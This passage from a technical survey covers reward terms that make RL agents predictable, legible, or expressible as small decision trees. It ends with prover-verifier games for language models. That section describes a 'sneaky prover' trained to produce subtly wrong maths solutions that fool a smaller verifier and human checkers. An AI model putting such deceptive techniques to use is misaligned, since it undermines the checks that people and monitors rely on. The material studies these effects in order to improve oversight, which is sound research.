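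The proof applies when predictability is the only objective. When the objective also includes return, training is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum of return minus k times the surrogate, which does not penalise an agent for choosing actions at random. This guarantee also assumes a simple linear critic and an accurate model of the environment. In practice, the method trains a network to predict the next state and estimates the surrogate from the size of the network's errors. A second critic estimates how much of this uncertainty is still to come.

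### Walkers and drivers

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested PARL on three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, the four-legged Ant and a running half-cheetah. They trained ten agents per setting and ran each for 50 episodes. In the table, k = 0 is an ordinary PPO agent. A lower entropy rate means more predictable behaviour, and the rate can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint angles.

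| k | Walker return | Walker entropy | Ant return | Ant entropy | Cheetah return | Cheetah entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

The cheetah became more predictable with no visible loss of return up to k = 0.25. The other two robots lost about 60% of their return at k = 0.5. Returns within each setting typically varied by 1,000 points or more, so the smaller differences between settings mean little.

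At k = 0.5, the Ant robot seems to have mostly stopped walking. Its episodes lasted 986 steps on average, longer than the ordinary agent's 808, and its recorded movements stayed within a tiny range. The standard Ant task gives 1 point per step for staying healthy, which would account for about 986 of the 1,218 points. An agent that maximised PARL's objective would give up at most about 3.5 points of discounted return (k times the drop in entropy rate), so the much larger loss must come from how the training works in practice.

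The simulated physics is deterministic, so the entropy figures for these robots mainly measure the learned model's error in predicting the next state. That error depends on the model as well as the robot.

A driving test on a crowded highway gave a more intuitive result. Agents with k = 0.5 slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.06, and their entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51. Their reward per step fell slightly because the task rewards speed, but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0. At a roundabout, agents trained for predictability kept a constant high speed to get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. This lowers the entropy rate, but a pedestrian might not find such a car easier to anticipate.

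In two grid tasks, PARL agents avoided or removed uncertainty in their surroundings. In one, a slippery area gave the robot a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, and the agents consistently took the dry route around it. In the other, the agents learned to start by pressing a switch that stopped the moving obstacles, at a small loss of reward. Both solutions are sensible, but the second shows that the penalty covers everything in the state, including other moving objects, so an agent can lower it by controlling its surroundings as well as by making its own behaviour more predictable.

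Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that people can understand an agent's behaviour. A robot that repeats a fixed routine of 10,000 moves in a deterministic world has an entropy rate of 0, but a person who hasn't memorised the routine can't say what comes next. Jarne Ornia and colleagues defined predictability in terms of standard inference algorithms and did not test whether people could predict their agents' behaviour.

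### Charging the agent for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, arrive at predictable behaviour by making the agent pay for what it observes. In their method, RPC, an encoder φ compresses each state s into a representation z, and the policy receives only z. Another network, m, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The reward becomes:

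$$\tilde{r} = r + \lambda\big(\log m(z' \mid z,a) - \log \phi(z' \mid s')\big)$$

The agent's reward is reduced by λ, the trade-off weight, times the number of bits it reads from the new state minus the number it had already predicted. For example, suppose a driving agent's encoder assigns a probability of 0.8 to the representation for "the car ahead is braking". If m had assigned it only 0.1, the difference is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits, so the penalty is 3λ. If m had assigned it 0.4, the difference is 1 bit and the penalty is λ.

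An agent can reduce this penalty by predicting better or by moving to states that are easier to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues compare a driver who tailgates and overtakes, and so has to watch the other cars closely, with one who stays in lane and keeps a longer distance. The designer sets a limit on the average number of bits per episode, and training adjusts λ to meet it. At the same bit rate, RPC achieved up to five times the return of a standard information bottleneck, which penalises each observation separately and doesn't reduce the penalty for predictable ones.

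RPC penalises an agent for the information its policy uses, while PARL penalises it for uncertainty about the next state. On the slippery floor, RPC would penalise only the slips that show up in the agent's representation, while PARL would penalise the risk of slipping whether or not slips show up there.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared RPC with a version of PARL built on SAC. On the half-cheetah, PARL with k = 1 had a return of 11,134 and an entropy rate of −0.02, compared with 6,004 and 2.55 for RPC with a 5-bit limit. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PARL with k = 1 was again far more predictable, but its return was 1,557, compared with 2,667 for RPC with a 2-bit limit. They call the comparison qualitative because RPC isn't designed to produce a low entropy rate. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary SAC agent, so it doesn't show how much either penalty reduces the return.

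Eysenbach and colleagues designed RPC to produce agents that are robust and generalise well, not to explain anything. The numbers in z have no assigned meaning, so a person can't read them. RPC's penalty limits the information that flows through the policy rather than the size of the policy.

### Rewarding a recognisable goal

Legibility rewards require a model of the observer. In the formulation that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced in 2013, the observer sees part of a path, ξ, and applies Bayes' rule to each possible goal g:

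$$P(g \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g)$$

P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The other factor is larger when the path is an efficient way to reach g:

$$P(\xi \mid g) = \frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi) - C(x \to g)\big)}{\exp\big(-C(x_0 \to g)\big)}$$

C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far, C(x → g) is the lowest cost of reaching g from the current position, and C(x₀ → g) is the lowest cost of reaching g from the start. Together they measure how much of a detour the path would be if g were the goal.

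In the hall with two doors, let cost be distance in metres. After driving 2 metres straight towards the right-hand door, the robot is 3.10 metres from it and 3.34 metres from the other. Because the start was equally far from both doors, the observer's estimate depends only on the remaining distances, and the right-hand door gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.24)), or 56%. If the robot instead drives its first 2 metres to a point 1.2 metres to the right and 1.6 metres ahead of the start, the distances are 3.41 and 4.05 metres. The probability rises to 66%, and the whole trip is about 31 centimetres longer.

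A path's legibility score averages this probability over time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here g* is the true goal, and the weight f(t) is larger early on, so a robot scores more for revealing its goal at the start than at the doorway.

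*Policy-legible MDPs* turn this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment's states, actions and rewards. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, build on this framework, which they proposed in 2024. Each possible goal has its own reward function and its own Q-values. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the legible reward for goal n as:

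$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_n(s,a)\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(\beta Q_m(s,a)\big)}$$

An action earns more reward if it is better for the true goal than for the other goals. Suppose the true goal is the right-hand door, and going straight has a Q-value of 10 for both doors. Going straight then earns 0.5. If curving right has a Q-value of 9.5 for the right-hand door and 8 for the left, it earns 0.82 with β at 1.

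This reward replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, so the task affects the agent only through the Q-values. It also scores each step separately, as if the observer had forgotten the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee such an agent always reaches its goal.

### When the modelled observer is a copy of the agent

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add legibility after training. They start with a set of trained policies, one of which the agent is following, and adjust its Q-values when it chooses an action:

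$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P_H(\pi_R \mid s,a)$$

P_H is the probability that the modelled observer gives to the agent's true policy, π_R, after seeing action a in state s. The method doesn't change training, so it is closely related to a reward-based loss but not strictly one. It also works for tasks without a final goal, because the observer has to identify a policy instead of a destination.

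Suppose going straight has a Q-value of 10 and leads the observer to give the true policy a probability of 0.5, while curving has a Q-value of 9.6 and leads the observer to give it a probability of 0.8. The robot goes straight if α is below about 0.85 and curves if α is above that.

Persiani and Hellström tested this in tunnels with obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent earned points for crossing its own colour, and hitting an obstacle ended the episode. The first two results below are shares of the points available for each colour. Legibility is the average probability that the observer assigns to the true policy, which would be 0.25 for an even guess among the four policies.

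| α | Own colour | Other colours | Tunnels completed | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent learned to keep off other colours, which made its own colour easier to identify. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only at high values of α. This holds for points, but even α = 0.1 raised the share of failed tunnels from 1% to 5%. A possible reason is that all four policies avoid obstacles, so an evasive move gives no information about the agent's colour and the legibility term favours other moves. The legibility scores may understate what an observer could learn, because each score uses a single step and a real observer would watch for longer.

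The modelled observer in this test had the same Q-values as the agent and knew all four policies. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) generalises this design by giving the observer model the same structure as the agent's own, though its probabilities can differ. The paper reports the same tunnel results. Its only user study tested which parts of a plan a robot should announce first, not how it should move.

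*The Mirror Agent Model* also adds saliency masks, which mark the cells that would best help the observer identify the agent's policy. In early examples, the masks showed the agent's own colour and the obstacles but left out the other colours. Those colours still affect the agent's choices when the legibility term is active, because the agent steers around them. A mask can therefore lead the observer to the right goal while omitting part of what produced the action.

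### Real observers

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* reports that earlier studies with people confirmed that legible robot motion conveys a robot's intent better. But the reinforcement learning methods above use a simulated observer both to train or adjust the agent and to score the result, so a good score shows only that the agent does well by the standard of that simulated observer.

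That model can be wrong in several ways. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier work on legible motion built its observer models by hand and proposes learning them instead. A person may also see the robot from an awkward angle or lose sight of it behind an object. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with several observers at once and lists the information available to them as one of the main differences between existing methods.

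People may also consider goals that the model leaves out. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots learn tasks by reinforcement learning and described what they thought was happening. Some inferred that a robot's goal was to learn about its environment, and one doubted that it had a goal. A Bayesian observer model that includes only two doors as possible goals cannot represent either possibility, because its probabilities for the two doors always add up to 1.

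### Leaders and followers

In a team of software agents, the observer model can match the real observer because the designer builds both. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a leader that knows which exit to use and a follower that has to work it out. When the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two exits apart for five steps and trails behind, and the pair needs 18 moves in total. The total falls to 16 when the leader takes a longer but clearer route, because the follower finds a shortcut.

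Their method, Multiagent Active Legibility (MAAL), pays the leader for each improvement in the follower's belief:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

D measures the gap between the follower's belief and the true goal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A step that misleads the follower makes the bonus negative.

A leader rewarded for progress may walk in circles to earn the bonus again. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop earns nothing extra if the follower's belief is the same every time the leader is in the same state. This condition is hard to meet when the follower remembers the leader's route, because its belief has usually changed by the time the leader returns to a state.

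In a maze with four exits, a pair of agents using Q-learning and MAAL with β at 0.01 scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for ordinary Q-learning agents. The ordinary agents had no system for inferring goals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legibility. Removing only the legibility bonus from two other algorithms lowered success from 20% to 15% in one case and by 10 percentage points in the other.

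Raising β to 0.1 made the follower's guesses more accurate but sharply reduced the pair's score, probably because the leader put too much effort into signalling. The follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes without the bonus and in nearly all of them with a large bonus.

Faria and colleagues found a similar limit with policy-legible MDPs. In their task, two agents had to collect six food items together, in an order the leader knew. Over about 250 simulations per grid size, pairs with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. On the largest grids, the follower identified each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner.

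The benefit was smaller when two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away. On a 10 × 10 grid, a legible leader cut the average time from 113 steps to 90. On a 15 × 15 grid, the follower still identified the next prey sooner with a legible leader, but teams took about 135 steps either way. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who takes a clearer but less direct route gives the prey more time to group together.

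### Training towards a stated habit

A designer can also avoid modelling an observer by telling people in advance how the agent tends to behave, then training it to match. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, do this with a *prior*, a list of how often the agent should take each action. Their objective subtracts a penalty for departing from it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\bar{a}_j - p_j\big)^2$$

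For each of the M actions j, pⱼ is the prior's share and āⱼ is the agent's average share over a batch of steps. In their example, the prior is 0% left turns, 60% straight moves and 40% right turns. An agent that averages 20%, 60% and 20% has a mean squared difference from the prior of (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. With λ = 2, the penalty is about 0.053.

Since the prior is the same in every state, a designer can write it without expert knowledge of the task, and anyone can understand it. The penalty applies to averages, so the agent can still make a definite choice in each state. On a 6 × 6 grid, the trained agent reached destinations on its left by turning right repeatedly. Maree and Omlin also trained two agents, one to avoid left turns and the other to avoid right turns, and each found short routes that followed its rule. They hope to use the method for investment advisers that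 favour, say, property over cryptocurrencies.

The evidence is a few example routes and a learning curve. Maree and Omlin did not test whether people predicted the agent better, or measure how much the rule reduced return. The penalty discourages left turns but does not forbid them, so "never turns left" is true of the routes they show but not guaranteed.

A stated habit helps only people who know about it. Someone who doesn't and sees the agent turn right will probably infer that its destination is on the right, even when it is on the left. Knowing the habit lets people exclude one of three actions in every state, which improves simulatability, but it doesn't explain why the network goes straight in one state and turns right in another.

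## Can an agent be rewarded for a simple policy?

A rule such as "never turn left" covers only part of an agent's behaviour, but a *decision tree* can cover all of it. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state, and the answers lead to an action. A tree for landing a spacecraft might be: "Is the lander falling faster than 1 metre per second? If yes, fire the main engine. If no, do nothing." A person can simulate a small tree by answering its questions.

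Decision trees are hard to train with the usual methods, which improve a network through many tiny changes to its weights. A question in a tree can't change gradually from being about speed to being about height. One solution is to let a neural network learn which questions to ask and penalize it for each one.

### Paying for each question

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) wraps the original task in a new one, called an *iterative bounding MDP* (IBMDP). The agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, initially as wide as possible, instead of the state. At each turn, it can take an ordinary action or test whether a feature is at or below some threshold, which narrows the bounds. An ordinary action changes the state as usual and resets the bounds to their widest values.

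Each question costs a small fee, ζ:

$$r'(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is an ordinary action} \\ -\zeta & \text{if } a \text{ is a question} \end{cases}$$

Without discounting, the agent therefore maximises its task return minus ζ times the number of questions it asks, so ζ is the trade-off weight.

If the policy depends only on the bounds and always responds to the same bounds in the same way, it is equivalent to a tree. An engineer can extract the tree as follows:

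1. Give the network the widest bounds.
2. If it picks an ordinary action, write that action down as the end of a branch.
3. If it picks a question, write the question down and repeat from step 2 with the bounds for "yes" and then with the bounds for "no".

The finished tree matches the network's behaviour exactly, so the engineer can discard the network.

Training needs one extra step. After every ordinary action the agent sees the widest bounds again, so its next observation contains no information about whether the action was good. Topin and colleagues add a second Q-network, Qₒ, which sees the real state s as well as the bounds o. It helps to calculate the training target but does not choose actions:

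$$y = r' + \gamma\, Q_o\big(s', o', \arg\max_{a} Q(o', a)\big)$$

### One small tree, step by step

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a two-by-two grid with the goal in the bottom-right cell. The features x and y both run from 0 to 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode, the agent loses 1 point for each question, moves don't change the score, and there is no discounting. The agent starts in the top-left cell, at x = 0.5 and y = 1.5.

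| Turn | Bounds the agent sees | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x 0–2, y 0–2 | Asks "x ≤ 1?" (yes) | −1 |
| 2 | x 0–1, y 0–2 | Moves right | 0 |
| 3 | x 0–2, y 0–2 | Asks "x ≤ 1?" (no) | −1 |
| 4 | x 1–2, y 0–2 | Moves down | +10 |

The agent incurs two penalties and scores 8. Its tree has one test, which moves the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. From either of the other two starting cells, the agent needs the test only once and scores 9, so its average score is 8.67.

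A larger tree could also test whether y ≤ 1 whenever x ≤ 1, then move right if it is and down if it isn't. This tree also always reaches the goal, but it performs an average of 2.33 tests per episode instead of 1.33. The smallest tree has no tests and always moves right, so it reaches the goal from only one of the three starting cells.

| Tree | Score, no fee | Score, fee of 1 | Score, fee of 6 |
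|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions | 10 | 7.67 | −4 |
| One question | 10 | 8.67 | 2 |
| No questions | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With any penalty above zero, asking the second question lowers the total reward. Above 5 points, asking even the useful question lowers it, so the best tree is a single action.

The agent receives a penalty each time it evaluates a question in its tree, so a large branch adds little to the total penalty if the agent rarely enters it. The penalty therefore favours short paths through the tree, but the tree itself can still be large.

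### The original experiments

Topin and colleagues compared their training method, CUSTARD, with VIPER, which fits a tree to a trained agent. They used 50 runs per method. In PrereqWorld, an agent has to make an item that requires other items first, and the best possible score is −4. In PotholeWorld, the agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. One lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two contain potholes that each subtract 5 points. The best possible score is 50.

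CUSTARD can use different learning algorithms. The table includes versions based on DQN, PPO and MFEC, which estimates Q-values from similar past states.

| Method | PrereqWorld score | Tree depth | PotholeWorld score | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (from a DQN) | −4.00 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| CUSTARD (DQN) | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| CUSTARD (PPO) | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| CUSTARD (MFEC) | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |

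In PrereqWorld, CUSTARD's trees were one or two levels shallower and scored almost the same. In PotholeWorld, the PPO version probably stayed in the safe lane most of the time, since always driving there earns about 45 points. The MFEC version came close to the maximum score, but its trees were almost ten levels deep.

With trees limited to two levels, every method scored at least 198.7 out of 200 on cartpole. However, when Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce the cartpole comparison in 2026, fitting a tree to an already trained agent worked better than CUSTARD.

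### Does the fee control the size of the tree?

A penalty for asking questions is most useful if changing it produces a range of trees, from short and rough to long and accurate. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested this on classification in *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*. The agent labels one data point after another, earning 1 point for a correct label and losing 1 for a wrong one. They define ζ as the reward for asking a question, so a larger penalty means a lower ζ. Even a positive ζ can discourage questions, because each question uses up a turn that could have earned a full point.

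They trained trees on datasets about wine, diabetes and banknotes at six values of ζ between −1 and 1. CUSTARD's trees were either very small, with at most two questions on the wine data, or very large, with up to 13 on the banknote data. When ζ was 0.6 or more, the agent generally kept asking questions and never gave a label.

Kohler and colleagues then proved that classification has a simpler form. The agent's label has no effect on which data point comes next, so the chance that the hidden point belongs to a class C depends only on the data points inside the current bounds. The expected reward for choosing label C is:

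$$R(o, C) = \frac{n_C - n_{\text{other}}}{n_C + n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here n_C is the number of points inside the bounds o that belong to class C, and n_other is the number that don't. If the bounds contain eight points and six are red, the label "red" has an expected reward of (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The bounds now give the agent all the information it needs, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem. A version of DQN built on this result, with a limit on depth, produced trees with two, four, six, seven and eight questions.

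### Why training gives up on questions

A second paper by the same team, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023), looked for the cause of CUSTARD's failures. The team built seven tasks with only 16 data points each, which a tree two levels deep could classify perfectly. Asking a question earned 0.5 points, so the correct tree earned 2 points every three turns. Neither of the two actor-critic algorithms they tried, one of them CUSTARD's version of PPO, consistently found the best trees.

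A version of the algorithm with tables instead of neural networks and no estimation error found the best tree every time. Replacing the policy table with a network made training settle on a worse tree after a few iterations. Replacing the Q-value table with a network made many runs fail, though some succeeded.

Kohler and colleagues explain this by noting that a question only helps if the agent has already learned how to use the answer, which it hasn't at the start of training. Guessing a label immediately looks better, so the probability of asking falls. The policy gradient for an action is proportional to the action's probability, so once questions become rare, the agent learns about them very slowly. Asymmetric PPO, the type of algorithm that CUSTARD uses, often produced trees with no questions.

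Their remedy removes that weighting and adds up the estimates from all earlier rounds, so that errors tend to average out. On two small datasets, it always achieved a better trade-off than asymmetric PPO. On the wine data, the trees for a high and a low ζ tested completely different features, so the best short tree may not be a cut-down version of the best long one. The convergence proof covers only classification. The number of possible bounds also grows quickly, and can reach 26⁴ (about 457,000) with 13 features, one threshold per feature and up to four questions in a row.

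### The hidden state is the main obstacle

The simpler form can't be used when actions affect what comes next, as they do for a robot or a lander. Kohler and colleagues (2026) show that training a tree then means learning to act under *partial observability*, where the agent must choose actions without seeing the full state. It must also choose them without memory or randomness, or its policy would not be an ordinary tree.

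Both restrictions matter in the two-by-two grid. An agent that remembered having just moved right could skip its next question, but its choice would depend on its past as well as on the current state. An agent that flipped a coin between moving right and moving down would eventually reach the goal without asking anything. With no penalty for moving and no discounting, it would score 10 and beat every tree at any fee above zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general result that, under partial observability, the best policy without memory may need randomness and may still be worse than the best policy with memory.

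Another difficulty for Q-learning is that the widest bounds look the same in every cell, so the value of an action there is an average over the cells where the agent tends to be. Changing the policy changes where the agent tends to be, which also changes the values of other observations. Even with complete knowledge of the environment, finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently.

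Kohler and colleagues trained agents on the grid at 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, where the one-question tree is the best deterministic policy. They repeated each run 100 times. None of the six algorithms found that tree often, and they most commonly produced a tree with no questions. The algorithms with a second network or table that takes the real state as input, as in CUSTARD, did better but were still unreliable.

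In a further test over many training settings, Q-learning found the best tree 3% of the time, but it found the best policy 50% of the time when it could see the state. Standard algorithms consistently found the best tree on a classification task with four data points, where the hidden state causes no difficulty. This is good evidence that partial observability is the main problem, although the tasks are tiny. Kohler and colleagues now advise researchers to imitate a trained agent or to train trees with a fixed structure instead.

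### Charging for each condition

Another approach is to charge for the length of the written policy. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, use lists of if-then rules, which the agent checks from top to bottom until one applies. Their score for a policy is:

$$\text{Fitness}(\pi) = \text{mean return} - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i$$

Here k is the number of rules and mᵢ is the number of conditions in rule i. When λ is 1, an extra condition is worth keeping only if it raises the mean return by more than 1 point. Unlike the penalty in an IBMDP, this one doesn't depend on how often the agent checks the condition.

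BASIL searches by evolution, so it doesn't need a gradient. It starts with 200 random rule lists, scores each one over five episodes, and creates new lists by combining and altering the best. It also keeps an archive of the best policy for each number of rules, so short policies survive alongside longer ones.

Shahnazari and colleagues compared BASIL with a DQN on three control tasks. The BASIL policies come from individual runs.

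| Task | BASIL return | DQN return | BASIL policy | Training time (BASIL / DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 1 rule, 2 conditions | under 4 s / 63 s |
| MountainCar | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 conditions | under 40 s / 184 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 conditions | under 90 s / 509 s |

The cartpole policy is easy to read. It pushes the cart right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes it left.

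The other two policies are longer than they need to be. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the third and fourth rules together cover every position, so the fifth can never apply. In almost every state, the list pushes right when the car is moving right and left otherwise, which takes one condition instead of seven.

In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the first rule never applies because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4. The second rule repeats a condition, and the third gives the same action as the default. Only two of the seven conditions matter. The search stops once it finds a nearly optimal policy, which took only seven generations in MountainCar, so the penalty probably had little time to remove unnecessary rules and conditions.

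### Fixing the form in advance

A designer can also guarantee a readable form without any penalty. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly with PPO. The tree makes hard yes-or-no choices when it acts, but the training algorithm treats each choice as if it were smooth when it calculates the gradient. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since nobody needs to read it to follow the policy.

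The designer sets the tree's maximum depth, which was seven in these experiments. A tree of that depth can have up to 255 nodes, counting both questions and actions. After Marton and colleagues removed redundant branches, the trees had 50.5 nodes on average. The table compares the trees' average returns over 25 test episodes with those of a neural network policy.

| Task | SYMPOL | Neural network |
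|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −72 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | 241 |

The tree is almost as good as the network on three of the five tasks, but it can't land the lander, a task that counts as solved at 200 points. Marton and colleagues say that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. A lander's safe speed depends on its height, but each split in a tree compares only one feature with a threshold, so the tree needs many splits to approximate a simple relationship between speed and height.

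One of their trees exposed a fault in an agent that had to get past lava to a goal in a grid task. The positions of the lava and the goal never changed, and the agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the team moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree tested for the goal itself.

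SYMPOL's depth limit caps the size of the tree but gives the agent no reason to stay below the cap. A reward term that penalizes each question or condition does, because adding one is worthwhile only if it increases return by more than the penalty. The designer can set this penalty in points of return instead of guessing the right depth. In principle this is a better way to set the trade-off between return and simplicity, but for trees in sequential tasks, reinforcement learning has so far been poor at finding the policies that score best under this reward. A designer who wants a range of sizes can instead train several trees with different depth limits and compare their returns.

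### A small tree can still be hard to understand

Penalizing a policy for the number of questions it contains doesn't make those questions meaningful. Topin and colleagues note that people can make sense of a tree's parts only if its inputs are interpretable. BASIL's cartpole rule meets this condition because it uses the pole's angle, which is easy to understand. A tree that tested whether pixel 3,412 was brighter than 0.4 would be just as short, but people couldn't interpret the result.

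A deep tree is hard to understand even when its features are clear. A tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, so a person can follow one path to check a single decision but can't keep the whole policy in mind. CUSTARD's best PotholeWorld trees were about that deep, although their only feature was the car's position on the road. Such a tree shows which lane the agent will choose at each position, but a reader would need a map of the potholes to understand why.

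## Can language models be rewarded for readable reasoning?

A language model, unlike a decision tree, produces words, so a designer can have it explain its answers and base part of the reward on those explanations.

A language model is a policy, like the one that controls the lander. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode ends when the response is complete. Developers first train the model to imitate human text, then improve its responses with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program or another model scores them. A policy gradient method such as PPO then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. If the score depends only on the answer, the reward does not directly encourage the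 model to keep this reasoning readable.

### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as they did checking those of a less optimized model.

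Kirchner and colleagues call a solution *legible* if people can check whether it is correct, whereas a legible robot movement is one that reveals the robot's goal. To keep solutions legible, they used a *prover-verifier game*, an idea that Anil and colleagues had tried on toy problems in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

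The prover plays two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The *helpful prover* should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky prover* should write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
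2. The prover learns both roles with PPO, using the new verifier's scores.

Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training examples change. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appears among its examples of incorrect solutions in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new trick.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with that solution included in the average:

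$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5, so V′ is 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, they earn 2.5 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 even if they are correct, because the verifier scored them below average.

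The game is designed to achieve two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised game, in which the provers can be any functions, has both properties. Language models don't meet that assumption, so the support for using the method on them comes from experiments.

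### What the game did for human checkers

In the main human test, 75 participants made 15,983 judgments, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. They became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and were correct much more often. Training the prover against the small verifier therefore made its solutions easier for people to check, even though no human had rated them during training.

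The game raised accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, and all the arithmetic after that was correct.

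People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from an earlier pilot with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. When the same pilot tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned role, human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This suggests that convincing a small model isn't enough to help people, but the pilot is too weak to be conclusive.

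The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failure.

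The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one dataset. The method also doesn't aim for faithfulness. A legible solution lets a reader check the answer, but the prover may have reached it in a different way.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

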